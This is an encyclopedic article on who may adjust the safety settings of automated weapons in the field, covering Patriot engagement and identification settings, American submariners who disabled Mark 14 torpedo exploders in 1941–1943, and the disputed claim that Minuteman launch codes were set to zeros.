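# Who may change the safety settings of automated weapons in the field

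## What can be adjusted on an automated weapon, and by whom

In an automated weapon, machinery or software does part of the work between finding a target and striking it. Examples include air-defence missile systems, homing torpedoes and many military drones. All of them have settings that determine what the weapon may attack, where and when, and how much a person has to confirm first. Some of these settings are safety-critical, meaning that a wrong value can make the weapon attack an unintended target or fail to protect its users. Weapon designers and the people who fight with the weapons have disagreed since at least the Second World War about who should be allowed to change these settings in the field.

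Patriot, an American surface-to-air missile system, is a good example of how much can be adjusted on an automated weapon. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual for its crews, describes it as the first fully automated, software-driven air-defence weapon in American service. A battery consists of a radar, a power plant, a set of antenna masts, up to eight launchers and a truck-mounted cabin, the engagement control station, where the crew sit during the air battle. One operator starts and monitors engagements, and another makes sure that the missiles do not attack friendly aircraft. Six batteries normally make up a battalion, which has its own control cabin. The Army has since added new missiles and a role against ballistic missiles, so the details below describe a battery as it was in 1987.

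### What a Patriot crew can set

The crew choose between two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer ranks the most threatening targets, and an operator must command each engagement. In automatic mode, the computer works through the list and launches by itself, while the operators watch and can step in. A separate switch sets identification to manual, where an operator labels every track (the radar's running record of one moving object), or automatic, where the computer labels them.

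The automatic labels come from a points system. The computer compares each object's position, speed, radio replies and jamming with criteria that the crew or the battalion entered beforehand. It adds points for friendly behaviour, subtracts them for suspicious behaviour, and every few seconds turns the total into a label such as friend, assumed friend, unknown or hostile. Much of setting the criteria involves marking out airspace, such as a corridor in which returning aircraft are safe or a zone that nobody should enter.

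Radio replies matter most in classifying an object. Identification friend or foe (IFF) sends a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. A valid reply in Mode 4, the secure military version, immediately classifies the object as a "true friend", regardless of its points. The crew enter the codes while starting the system, and the operators can turn the signal on and off from the console.

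The crew can also enter up to 16 places to defend, with six active at a time. Each is entered as a point with a radius and a priority from 1 to 8. The computer ranks targets by the most important place they threaten. It considers threats to the battery itself only if someone has entered the battery as one of these places.

To align the system, the crew measure where the radar and launchers stand and which way they face, write the figures on paper forms, carry the forms to the cabin and type them in. An error in these figures can undermine every later step that relies on them. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter from a later manual, calls proper placement and alignment of the launchers critical against ballistic missiles.

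The last group of controls prevents firing. A hold-fire, cease-fire or engage-hold order against a target stops the computer from proceeding towards a launch against it. A switch that shuts down the radar also destroys any missiles already in flight. Each launcher has a key-type switch that its crew turn only when the commander authorises it, and until then the cabin does not control the launcher. This switch is a simple inhibit, a device or software condition that prevents firing until someone removes it.

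### Degrees of autonomy

Changing Patriot's engagement mode changes how American policy classifies the weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that the Pentagon's categories depend on the human operator's role rather than the sophistication of the technology.

In plain automation, the lowest level, a machine runs through a fixed sequence after a person or another machine starts it. A Patriot launcher, for example, begins the missile's countdown when it receives a launch instruction. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. With early versions of the Switchblade 600, a small American attack drone, an operator flew the drone for most of its journey and gave up control only for the final dive at a target already chosen. An operator-supervised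 weapon selects targets itself while a person monitors it and can halt it. Patriot in automatic mode fits this description fairly well. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets with no further intervention. The Israeli Harpy drone, which has been able to find and destroy enemy radars on its own since the early 1990s, arguably qualifies.

Those last two judgements need some care, because the same hardware can fit more than one category. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recounts that the American company Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission alone, and that the company has marketed them with an operator in a supervisory role. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on whether to engage. A drone that could run as an autonomous weapon therefore reportedly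 runs as a semi-autonomous one, partly by design and partly by operating procedure. This makes the degree of autonomy itself a setting, and probably the most important one on the weapon.

The default level of human control may be changing. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes revised American targeting doctrine that anticipates a shift from systems in which humans initiate actions to systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

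### Operator, commander, design authority

Three levels of authority usually govern these settings. The operator runs the weapon in the field. The commander is responsible for how the unit uses it and may order operators to change its mode. The design authority is the organisation that is responsible for the weapon's design and approves changes to it.

The operators who can change a setting may not have the authority to decide it. The Patriot console has three switches for the weapons-control status, which determines how freely the battery may fire, but higher headquarters tells the crew which one to press. The battalion can also change the status remotely, and the battery's computer accepts the change automatically. Operators select the engagement mode according to the unit's standing procedures, so the commander has in effect made much of that choice in advance.

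The U.S. Army also divides data entry between battalion and battery. Where possible, the battalion enters the data all its batteries share, such as defended places and identification criteria, and sends it to them by data link. Each battery enters the data specific to its site, such as the position and direction of its radar. The batteries share identification criteria because neighbouring batteries using different criteria may give the same aircraft different labels, and someone at battalion would then have to resolve the conflict during a battle.

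The crew cannot change the number of points assigned to each kind of behaviour. It can only choose among three complete sets of points, for peacetime, heightened alert and war. The missile arrives in its canister as a certified round, and the crew's only maintenance tasks are to inspect the outside and replace a humidity indicator.

An employment setting is one that the designers meant field personnel to change, such as the mode, the area, the duration or the choice among the three sets of points. An engineering change alters the hardware, the software or a trained model, and normally needs the design authority's approval. Rewriting the points would be an engineering change. The Army made another around the time of the 1991 Gulf War, when it put a new fuze in its missiles that can work against either aircraft or ballistic missiles. The software then set the fuze's mode from the mission selected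 for the missile, so the engineering change had created a new employment setting.

A change to an employment setting is unsanctioned if it is made without approval from whoever holds authority over that setting. For example, a crew that switched to the wartime points in peacetime, against orders, would be making an unsanctioned change even though it would leave the design unchanged.

The two kinds of change can be hard to tell apart, even when everyone has approved them. Suppose a battery is in automatic engagement mode and higher headquarters have declared its area "weapons free", so the computer may engage unknown objects as well as hostile ones. The computer normally displays a target for a set time before launching so that the operators can review it, but this time can be set anywhere from 30 seconds to zero, and the crew have set it to zero. If they then become uneasy about the automatic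 labels and switch identification to manual as a precaution, every new track starts out as unknown, and the computer may engage it without giving them time to review it. The only remaining safeguard is a final IFF check just before launch, which the computer skips if the IFF equipment is out of order.

The unit can make each of these choices without changing any code. Together, they mean the weapon may fire at a friendly aircraft before anyone has had time to identify it. If the design authority had tested the automatic mode only with working IFF and a few seconds for review, it would have no evidence of how the system behaves in this state. The battery would be outside its tested range, which is the set of settings and conditions for which there is test evidence that the weapon behaves as intended. The crew could not have learned this from the list of permitted values.

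Testing alone probably could not close the gap. Two engagement modes, two identification modes, three sets of points, three weapons-control statuses and 31 review times (in whole seconds) give 1,116 combinations, even before anyone draws a corridor or enters a place to defend. Many of these are equivalent in practice, because the review time has no effect in semi-automatic mode. But testers would have to try each of the rest against different kinds of air traffic, with different pieces of equipment broken.

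### Two errors that pull against each other

Most safety-critical settings have no extreme that is safe, because the weapon can go wrong in two ways. It can attack the wrong thing, which is called an unintended engagement, or it can fail to stop a real attack. Changing a setting to make one error rarer generally makes the other more common.

The clearest example of an adjustable setting is the weapons-control status, which determines what the computer may engage automatically. Under "weapons hold" it may engage nothing, though the crew may still engage a hostile target by hand. Under "weapons tight" it may engage objects labelled hostile, and under "weapons free" it may also engage unknown ones. It may never engage objects labelled friendly. Changing the status from hold to free therefore catches more attackers, including those the points system could not classify, but it also endangers every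 friendly or civilian aircraft that has not been labelled friendly.

A little arithmetic shows why no one status is right everywhere. Let *p* be the probability that an unknown object is an attacker, *M* the harm of letting an attacker through and *F* the harm of shooting down something innocent. Holding fire has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Firing is the lesser evil only when

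*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If shooting down the wrong aircraft would be ten times as bad as missing an attacker, the crew should be about 91 per cent sure before they fire. If missing the attacker would be four times as bad as shooting down the wrong aircraft, because the battery is guarding a crowded port, they need to be only 20 per cent sure. These ratios are invented, and no crew could estimate them precisely, but the formula separates two things that change with the situation: how likely an unknown object is to be an enemy, and how bad each mistake would be. A learned system, whose behaviour comes from training on data, often combines both in a single number, the decision threshold, which is the score above which it reports or acts on a match.

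The U.S. Army advises its Patriot units to use weapons hold as the general rule, with few or no exceptions, when friendly aircraft need the most protection. It suggests hold zones over refuelling areas and fighter patrols, where an unknown aircraft is quite likely to be friendly. It recommends weapons tight where enemy aircraft are few and friendly ones still need a high degree of protection. Weapons free is meant to maximize engagements of hostile and unknown targets inside a designated free-fire zone.

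The list of defended places involves the same trade-off, though less obviously. According to *FM 3-01* (2020), the U.S. Army's doctrine for air and missile defence, there will be more places worth defending than the available forces can protect. Commanders therefore have to leave some off the list, and the computer will not rank an aircraft as urgent for heading toward one of those places.

### Why crews want changes and designers resist them

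Field personnel know things that the designers could not have known. For example, the lowest angle at which the radar searches has to suit the hills and valleys around the site. If the angle is too high, low-flying aircraft can pass beneath the search area, and if it is too low, the radar searches the ground needlessly. Only someone who has seen the terrain can set the angle correctly, so the Army leaves it to the crew.

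Crews are also short of time. A full radar survey of the terrain takes a while, so when combat is imminent the crew may skip it and keep searching at the angle they first estimated. The Army preferred the automatic engagement mode for its speed too, because it expected future battles to be intense. Equipment also breaks or becomes a nuisance. One Patriot function prompts the operator every minute for help in classifying certain jamming targets. If the prompts become too frequent, the Army tells the operator to switch the function off and says that this does not degrade the system, an assurance the crew would not have if they had switched it off on their own initiative.

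Designers argue for restrictions partly because their test results may not apply to a weapon that someone has since adjusted. The Congressional Research Service notes that American policy requires new testing after changes to an autonomous system's operating state.

Crews also often cannot see what a change has done. The Army advises batteries not to alter their search sectors in normal circumstances, because an alteration can only reduce coverage and may delay or prevent the detection of a target. If a battery does alter its sector, the map in the battalion's cabin still shows the old, larger one. An alert and a status page report the change, but an officer who looks only at the map will rely on coverage the battery no longer provides.

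The alignment data allow a more serious mistake. The crew enter the radar's position and whether they got it from a proper survey, a modified survey or a map. The battalion's computer can correct a battery's direction errors by comparing two radars' reports of the same aircraft, but it does not do this for a battery whose position and alignment are both entered as "survey". A crew in a hurry who read their position off a map, aligned the radar by compass and entered "survey" for both would have switched off the process that might have caught their mistake.

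## American submariners who disabled their torpedoes' magnetic exploders, 1941–1943

In the Second World War, American submarine captains in the Pacific deliberately disconnected the magnetic exploders in their torpedoes, unlike a hurried Patriot crew, which could switch off a safeguard without realising it. The captains did this against orders because they believed the exploders were letting targets escape, and they were largely right. Some of them also hid what they had done, which made it harder for others to work out what was wrong with the torpedoes.

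The weapon was the Mark 14, a steam-driven torpedo weighing about a ton and a half. It could run 4,500 yards at 46 knots or 9,000 yards at 31.5 knots. It followed a course and depth that the crew had set and did not seek its target. A device in the warhead, the Mark 6 exploder, set off the charge. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, whose engineers worked at a torpedo station in Newport, Rhode Island, had design authority over both the torpedo and the exploder.

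### How the Mark 6 exploder worked

Large warships of the 1920s had armour and sacrificial outer compartments along their sides, but little protection underneath. An explosion a few feet below the keel could break a ship in two. The Bureau therefore wanted an exploder that would fire as the torpedo passed beneath the hull.

Frank Blazich, a Smithsonian curator, describes for the U.S. Naval Institute how the magnetic exploder worked. After launch, water turned an impeller that powered a generator. A coil wound around a metal rod produced a small, fluctuating voltage as the torpedo moved through the earth's magnetic field. A steel hull distorts that field, so the voltage changed suddenly near a ship. The change tripped an electronic switch, which sent current to a solenoid, and a chain of levers then released a spring. The spring drove two firing pins into a percussion cap, which set off the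 warhead.

The Mark 6 also had a contact trigger. If the torpedo struck a hull, the jolt dislodged a ring and released the same spring and pins. To protect the submarine, the detonator moved into position only after the torpedo had run about 450 yards.

The captain chose the ship, but the Mark 6 exploder set off the warhead based on a sensor reading, when nobody could intervene. This was an early form of automated firing decision, although a very narrow one. Under today's American categories, the torpedo would probably count as semi-autonomous because a person had selected the target. The voltage needed to trip the switch worked like a decision threshold fixed in hardware. The torpedo exploded early if the threshold was too easy to reach, and passed under the ship without exploding if it was too hard to reach.

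No single sensitivity setting suited every ocean. According to Frederick Milford's technical history for the American Naval Submarine League, the Mark 6 responded to changes in the horizontal part of the magnetic field. Where the earth's field points steeply downward, as it does at Newport, at an angle of about 60 degrees, these changes are sharpest directly under a ship. Near the magnetic equator the field is almost horizontal, and a device tuned for Newport may work badly. The German navy let its crews adjust the sensitivity for latitude, but this proved unsatisfactory and the navy soon abandoned it.

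The Bureau had very little evidence of how the exploder performed at any latitude, and the tropical Pacific was outside the range it had tested. In 1926 Newport fired two live torpedoes with the new exploder at an old submarine. The first passed underneath without exploding and the second broke the boat in two. According to *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau's official wartime history, Newport never carried out another destructive test of the magnetic exploder before the war, and it ran most of its other tests at the same magnetic latitude.

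The crews could not have discovered this in peacetime, because the Bureau kept the exploder secret from them. The Bureau issued a dummy version without the magnetic part and did not release the real one until the summer of 1941, and then only in small numbers.

### Torpedoes that ran too deep

The first fault to emerge was that the Mark 14 ran about 10 feet deeper than its crew had set it. The error was unrelated to the exploder and came mostly from where the torpedo's designers had placed the depth sensor.

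A torpedo measures its depth by water pressure, but the pressure on a moving surface also depends on speed. At the nose, it is higher than the true depth would give, by an amount that grows with the square of the speed. Milford puts the excess at 39 feet of seawater at 30 knots and 88 feet at 45 knots. Along the tapering tail, where the Mark 14 had its sensor, the pressure is lower than the true depth would give. If the shortfall were only a tenth of the 88 feet, a 45-knot torpedo would measure its depth as nearly 9 feet too shallow and dive to correct the error.

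Newport checked running depth with a recorder that, like the torpedo's depth gear, measured pressure. The recorder was mounted in the test head, where its reading was low by almost the same amount as the depth gear's, so the two readings agreed. Both instruments read correctly in a tank of still water because the error appeared only when the torpedo was moving. Newport sometimes fired torpedoes through nets as an independent check, but it discounted the net results when they differed from the recorder's.

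The test heads caused a second error. They were lighter than the real warheads, whose explosive charge grew from 507 pounds to 668, so a torpedo that had passed its trials became nose-heavy in service. Crews could not discover these errors in practice shots because they always set the torpedoes to pass under the target to avoid damage. In 1938, torpedoes from a destroyer exercise off California came up with mud on their noses, although the water was 90 feet deep, but the Bureau's investigator paid more attention to signs of poor maintenance.

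The Bureau responded in much the same way when war patrols began to fail. *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011) quotes a staff officer's account of an inspection at Pearl Harbor in January 1942. The Bureau's expert secretly turned a torpedo's gyroscope backwards to see whether the crew would notice. They did, and the officer recalled no other fault in their procedures, but the expert's report still blamed the crews.

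Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who had just taken command of the submarines based in western Australia, measured the depth himself. On 20 June 1942 his crews fired torpedoes from 850 yards into a fishing net moored in Frenchman's Bay. One torpedo set to run at 10 feet cut the net at 25 feet. According to another account from the Naval Submarine League, the holes showed that the torpedoes ran 11 to 15 feet too deep, and Lockwood risked his career by testing ordnance without the Bureau's approval.

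The Bureau rejected the result, arguing that Lockwood had not balanced the torpedoes properly. He modified the test heads to meet the objection, fired again and got the same result. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, then pressed the Bureau, and on 1 August it confirmed that the torpedoes ran 10 feet too deep. American submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat by the time of the net tests. Until the Bureau could modify the weapon, captains set it to run 10 feet shallower than the depth they wanted. This needed no engineering change, because they already chose the depth setting when they used the weapon.

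### Explosions short of the target

The depth error had been hiding the next fault. Early in 1942 the Bureau had recommended setting torpedoes to pass 10 feet beneath the keel. Because of the error, they passed about 20 feet beneath it, too far for the magnetic trigger to work reliably. A torpedo that failed to explode might have run too deep, been badly aimed or been defective.

Once torpedoes ran at the right depth, many of them exploded too soon. A torpedo running shallower than the bottom of the hull entered the ship's magnetic field from the side, and a badly adjusted exploder could fire about 50 feet short of the ship. Waves could also jolt a shallow torpedo into exploding. *The Great Torpedo Scandal*, an account by a former commander of the American submarine force from the Council of American Ambassadors, points out that a premature explosion looked like a perfect hit through a periscope,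 because the burst was in line with the target and the column of water hid the ship. More than one captain reported sinking a ship that was undamaged.

This partly explains why the two sides disagreed about how many torpedoes exploded early. Submariners believed about 10 per cent did, while the Bureau, working from combat reports, put the figure at no more than 2 per cent. In 1939 Newport had reported unexplained early explosions, and a visiting physicist had identified four causes and warned the Bureau that the engineers were not testing the exploder properly.

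The worst case may be that of the submarine *Tunny*, which fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range on 9 April 1943. The Navy historian Cox (2017) concludes in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* that seven would have hit, but they exploded early and only lightly damaged one carrier.

### What the captains changed, and what they reported

According to Cox, nearly all the captains who suspected the magnetic trigger asked for permission to disconnect it and were refused. The Navy insisted on the trigger because torpedoes were scarce and an explosion under the keel was supposed to sink a ship with a single shot, while contact hits might take several.

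Some captains disconnected the magnetic exploder anyway. The first case Milford mentions was in December 1941, when Jacobs, the captain of *Sargo*, ordered it disconnected on his first war patrol and got into considerable difficulty as a result. Later captains were more discreet. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, reports that many put to sea with the exploder active, as ordered, and disconnected it once out of sight of land. The practice was common by mid-1943, though nobody seems to have counted how many boats did it.

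These changes were unsanctioned, and the setting was safety-critical because early explosions revealed the submarine's position and may have contributed to the loss of one or two boats. A captain relying on contact hits also needed more torpedoes for each ship than the Navy expected him to use, and he had to account for them in his patrol report. Cox writes that some captains inflated the estimated tonnage of their targets, because a bigger ship justified more torpedoes. He names no captains and gives no figures, so it is hard to say how common this was.

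False or incomplete reports could mislead an investigator in several ways, most simply by diluting the rate of early explosions. Suppose one torpedo in ten with a live magnetic trigger exploded early, as the submariners believed. If crews had secretly disconnected half of all triggers, the reported rate would have been one in twenty, half the true rate for live triggers. To bring it down to the Bureau's 2 per cent, crews would have had to disconnect four out of every five. That seems too many, so concealment probably explains less of the disagreement than early explosions that captains mistook for hits.

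The tonnage figures mattered because a ship's size affected how the exploder behaved. The formula the Bureau later issued for using the magnetic trigger used the target's width and draught (how deep the hull sits in the water), along with latitude and course. An inflated tonnage would suggest the wrong draught, so anyone using the patrol reports to learn which settings caused early explosions would have had bad data.

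The most serious loss was probably evidence about the contact trigger. A torpedo with its magnetic trigger disconnected depends entirely on the contact trigger, so every solid hit tests it. The Navy needed that test, but the captains' reports did not state which torpedoes they had altered. If they had, someone could have compared the two groups and might have noticed how often the altered torpedoes hit a ship without exploding.

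### Nimitz's order and Christie's exception

Lockwood moved to Pearl Harbor in early 1943 to command the Pacific Fleet's submarines, and took up the argument over the exploder. On 27 April the Bureau acknowledged that the magnetic trigger tended to fire early at depth settings of 12 feet or less, and recommended disconnecting it at those settings. In May it proposed that torpedoes should arm after 700 yards instead of 450, which it expected to make the exploder 10 to 30 per cent more effective, subject to a list of further conditions. King rejected the proposal, which would have ruled out some of the closest shots.

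Lockwood then asked Admiral Chester Nimitz, the commander of the Pacific Fleet, to let him disconnect the trigger altogether. He had his captains' reports and, independent of them, decoded Japanese radio messages describing torpedoes that exploded early. Nimitz agreed, and on 24 June 1943 ordered his submarines and destroyers to disconnect the magnetic trigger on all torpedoes. The Bureau's history places the order a month later, but most accounts give June. Lockwood passed the order on, and Defense Media Network's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal* notes that it made official what many captains were already doing.

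The Bureau asked for an explanation the next day. Nimitz replied that the exploder was ineffective, and that it was impractical for crews to select the conditions under which the Bureau wanted them to use it. The second reason would hold even if the Bureau's instructions were technically correct, because a captain attacking at night cannot work through latitude, draught and course before each shot.

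The order did not cover Lockwood's old command in Australia, which was outside Nimitz's authority and now led by Rear Admiral Ralph Christie. Christie had worked on the magnetic exploder at Newport as a young officer, and he kept it in use, specifying depth settings for different classes of target. A documentary that Matthews quotes attributes his decision to his role in the design and adds that he told his crews not to tamper with the device. The Bureau's history gives a more favorable explanation, that Christie was dissatisfied with the exploder but feared that if his command gave it up as well, nobody would develop it further during the war.

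For at least several months, submarines followed different rules for the same torpedo, depending on where they were based. This could have been a useful comparison, but the trigger stayed in use in southern waters, where it worked badly, while boats in the northern latitudes for which Newport had designed it had switched it off. The captain of *Grouper* protested to Christie in September 1943 that he was spoiling good chances to prove "a really useless mechanism". Christie wrote "We are licked" in his diary and gave way, in December 1943 by Milford's account or in March 1944 by others.

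### Contact pins that failed

With the magnetic trigger off, early explosions stopped, and it became obvious that many torpedoes were hitting ships without exploding. On 24 July 1943 *Tinosa* stopped a huge Japanese oil tanker with her first two salvos. Her captain, Dan Daspit, then fired torpedo after torpedo into the motionless ship from an ideal angle. None exploded, and he took his one remaining torpedo home for examination.

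Lockwood had torpedoes fired at the underwater cliffs of the Hawaiian island of Kahoolawe. One failed to explode, and divers recovered it. The exploder had released its firing pins, but they had not struck the cap hard enough. To reproduce the fault, his staff filled ten warheads with concrete, fitted them with exploders and dropped them 90 feet onto a steel plate. Seven of the exploders failed, but when the staff tilted the plate so that the warheads hit it at a glancing angle, the exploders worked.

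The firing pins moved at right angles to the torpedo's direction of travel. A square hit stopped the torpedo so abruptly, at about 500 times the force of gravity, that the pins jammed against their guides or bent the guides. The best-aimed shots were therefore the most likely to fail. The same mechanism had worked well in a torpedo that ran at 33.5 knots, but the Mark 14 ran at 46, which almost doubled the forces. Nobody had tested it at that speed against a hard target.

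Ten drops are a small sample, and they covered only the worst angle, but the result was very different from the official figures. In mid-1943 the submarine command at Pearl Harbor had reported just nine contact failures to the Bureau, out of more than 1,800 torpedoes fired and over 600 hits.

Lockwood's workshops made lighter pins. *Barb* sailed on 30 September with 20 modified torpedoes, and by mid-October every boat leaving Pearl Harbor had them. The Bureau had meanwhile found the same fault by firing torpedoes at armour plate in Chesapeake Bay. It adopted the lighter pin and added a stronger spring.

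### Were the captains right to do it?

The captains have the better case on the technical question. The magnetic trigger was unreliable where they were fighting, they had asked permission before disabling it, and the people who refused were not under fire. Rear Admiral William Blandy, the head of the Bureau, later told Newport that the failure to test the exploder properly reflected badly on both organisations.

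But a captain who rightly distrusted the magnetic trigger could still make his torpedo less effective by disconnecting it. Until August 1942, torpedoes meant to hit a ship's side often ran too deep and passed underneath, where the magnetic trigger sometimes exploded them close enough to damage the ship. A captain who disconnected the trigger in those months, as Jacobs did, removed the only feature that could make up for the depth error, which he could not measure at sea. Milford thinks the magnetic trigger accounted for some, and perhaps a large fraction, of the 1.4 million tons of merchant shipping that American submarines sank up to August 1943.

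Concealment may also have delayed the discovery of the contact fault. After Nimitz's order made disabling the magnetic exploders open and universal, the Navy took less than four months to find, explain and fix the fault. Captains had been disabling them in private for much longer. Open records could hardly have helped before August 1942, while the depth error was spoiling so many shots. After that, they might have led the Navy to the fault several months earlier if the Bureau had believed them, which is far from certain.

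Alpher, an independent researcher, argues in two articles that the Bureau was neither bumbling nor unresponsive. The second, the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective*, uses a declassified manual from October 1944 to show that the Bureau had produced much-improved versions of the Mark 6, in which an electric detonator replaced the troublesome pins. He also describes two new magnetic exploders, the Mark 9 and Mark 10, and suggests that aircraft torpedoes fitted with the Mark 9 helped sink the battleship *Yamato* in April 1945. Alpher's father worked on the Mark 9 and wrote its manual.

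This is decent evidence that the idea behind the Mark 6 was sound and that the Bureau kept working on it, but weaker evidence of combat use. The *Yamato* claim rests largely on the date of the manual, and the Bureau's own history describes two new magnetic exploders as only ready for fleet trials when the war ended. The evidence has little bearing on the refusals of 1942 and early 1943, when captains had to use the exploder they were issued.

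A stronger defence of the Bureau is that the evidence it received was contradictory. Some captains reported hits with more than 60 per cent of their torpedoes, while others with the same equipment in the same waters reported fewer than 10 per cent, which looks like a difference in skill. Two-fifths of attacks took place at periscope depth between 7 p.m. and 6 a.m., when results were hard to judge. The Bureau had also recommended a stronger firing spring before the end of 1942. Captains who concealed their changes added to the confusion that made the Bureau doubt them.

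The Bureau had not approved Lockwood's net tests either. But he recorded the tests and sent in the figures, and when the Bureau objected to his method, he changed it and fired again. Within six weeks of the first test, the Bureau had confirmed the fault. Torpedoes had no automatic record of changes, so if a captain disconnected the trigger at sea and left it out of his report, the Bureau had nothing to check. But captains had little reason to expect the Bureau to listen to them as it had to an admiral, and Jacobs had got into trouble after being open about disconnecting the trigger.

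## The disputed claim that Minuteman launch codes were set to zeros

Bruce Blair, a former Air Force officer, accused Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, of disabling a safeguard on its Minuteman missiles by setting a secret code to eight zeros and letting every crew know it. The Air Force denies this. In Blair's account, the missile crews followed orders, unlike the American submarine captains, who disabled a device against their superiors' orders.

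Minuteman is an intercontinental missile that has been based in underground silos since 1962. It does not choose its own targets, but designers could put the kind of lock in dispute on almost any weapon.

### What a coded inhibit does

Anyone with the key to a Patriot launcher's switch can turn it. A coded inhibit is stricter because it blocks a step in arming or launching until someone enters a particular number, which a person outside the crew keeps. The crew may have the weapon, the keys and the training and still be unable to fire, so in practice the authority to fire has moved from the crew to whoever holds the code.

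The lock works only while the crew do not know the code. An eight-digit code has 100 million possible values, which makes it hard to guess, but a crew who already know it can enter it as one more step in the launch procedure.

The best-known coded inhibit is the permissive action link. *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004) distinguishes this lock, which is inside the nuclear weapon behind a tamper-resistant barrier, from a use control system, which regulates the missile or other vehicle that carries the weapon. Bellovin, a computer scientist who has researched the history of these locks, thinks Blair confused the two. By Bellovin's definitions, the Minuteman lock was a use control system, so it would not have protected a warhead that someone had removed from its missile.

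The two devices also had different purposes. The United States kept nuclear weapons with its allies and near the West German border, where an invading army might capture them or a desperate junior officer might use one. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for the American nuclear weapons in Europe (Commonplace Facts, *The Nuclear Launch Code*, 2020). The order did not cover missiles in the United States. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists an August 1963 document called "Permissive Link for Minuteman", which suggests that officials considered those missiles separately.

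*When your security is too secure* (Bellovin, 2025) says the coded switches on missiles based in the United States were meant to stop launch officers from misbehaving. Senior officers had access to the codes. The older protection required two people to turn two keys, several metres apart, within a few seconds of each other. Bellovin has read that launch officers all worked out how to defeat it alone, by fastening a spoon to one key and pulling it with a string while turning the other.

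A Minuteman crew had to enable a missile before they could launch it, and the disputed claim is that the codes for this step were set to zeros. An officer who manages the codes today told Air Force Global Strike Command that enabling a missile is like cocking a single-action pistol.

### What Blair claimed

Blair was a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974, according to *Q&A* (Jacobson, 2018). He published his claim in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) on 11 February 2004. By his account, he had asked Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, about the locks a month earlier. McNamara replied that he had personally seen to their installation and considered them essential for preventing an unauthorised launch. When Blair told him that everyone had known the combination, McNamara said, "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged," and asked, "Who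 the hell authorized that?"

Blair wrote that SAC had quietly chosen the zeros to get around the safeguard, because it worried less about unauthorised launches than about the locks interfering with a wartime order. The zeros were still in use when he served, and his launch checklist required the crew to make sure that "no digits other than zero had been inadvertently dialed into the panel". He wrote that the locks became active in 1977.

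The essay supported the claim with one officer's memory of two years' service and his report of a private conversation about events some forty years earlier. It included no documents.

### The denial and Blair's reply

The story spread widely in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. The Pentagon answered that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM" (a Minuteman missile), according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), which cites *Foreign Policy* magazine. Blair quotes the same sentence with the words "enable or launch".

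In that sentence, the Air Force denies using one particular number but leaves open whether crews already had everything they needed to enable a missile, which matters much more for safety. According to Commonplace Facts, the Air Force also told Congress that a launch requires commands from two separate control centres, using codes that the centres do not store. Blair objected that the Air Force had presented the modern procedure as though it applied throughout the 1970s, without mentioning a major change in 1977.

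Blair (2015) supported his claim with technical manuals. The manual in force in June 1973 shows a panel with eight numbered thumbwheels and specifies that "under normal conditions" they are set to 00000000. This alone proves little, because a combination lock has to show some number when nobody is using it. The 1978 manual also specifies a resting position, a row of P7s.

The launch procedures are better evidence. In the 1973 checklist, a crew member turned a switch to "enable", and there was no step for entering a code. The 1978 checklist adds a step in which the crew dial in an unlock code before turning the switch. The comparison is imperfect because the 1973 manual was for the Minuteman II and the 1978 manual was for the Minuteman III. But Blair adds that no earlier manual in the series, going back to 1962, mentions unlock codes.

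Blair's best evidence comes from SAC's declassified history of 1977. SAC wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. Each crew would then be on duty more often, so SAC planned to let one of the two officers sleep during a shift. That weakened the rule that two people must always watch each other, so SAC needed a technical safeguard to make up for it. The history, as Blair quotes it, describes ending the launch control centre's "independent launch capability" by "removing the launch enable code". A new panel would enable the missiles only after the crew received an unlock code in the message ordering the launch.

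SAC removed the code from the control centres in 1977, so the centres must have held it until then. It is therefore very likely that crews could previously enable their missiles without receiving a code from anyone.

### What remains unproven

The passage from SAC's history does not give the code as eight zeros. Zero may have been the wheels' neutral position, with the panel storing some other number that the switch released. The 1973 manual fits this reading fairly well because it describes the switch as making a "secure code" available. If this reading is right, the Air Force's denial could be literally true and Blair could have remembered the panel correctly, though the crew would have had the same power either way.

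SAC's intention is harder to establish. Blair cites no order or letter in which SAC chose zeros to defeat the lock, and his descriptions of the 1977 change differ. In 2004 he wrote that SAC had activated locks that were already there, but in 2015 he wrote that it had replaced the panels. If the old panel could have worked with a secret code, SAC left a real lock open; if not, the Air Force had installed something weaker than McNamara believed. The panel's thumbwheels, labeled "code insert", suggest that it could have taken a secret code but do not prove it.

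The claim is also less certain for the 1960s than for the 1970s. Blair was not yet a launch officer, and for those years he relies mainly on the absence of unlock codes from the manuals. He says thousands of older crew members could confirm his account of the zeros, but he quotes none of them.

Outside experts have mostly sided with Blair, though without adding much evidence. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control scholar, reviewed information from Blair and concluded that Blair was right about "the major historical narrative", in remarks reproduced by Commonplace Facts. Lewis meant that SAC generally resisted technical safeguards because it feared they would make the weapons harder to use. That makes the story of the zeros more plausible but does not confirm it. Bellovin criticised Blair's terminology in 2004 but was not particularly surprised by the code.

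In a review of Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control*, Blair (2014) credits Schlosser with showing a wider pattern in which the military's need for usable weapons overrode safety, and even presidents and defense secretaries were often unaware of the dangers. Schlosser agreed with him, so Blair's praise is not independent support for his own claim about the code.

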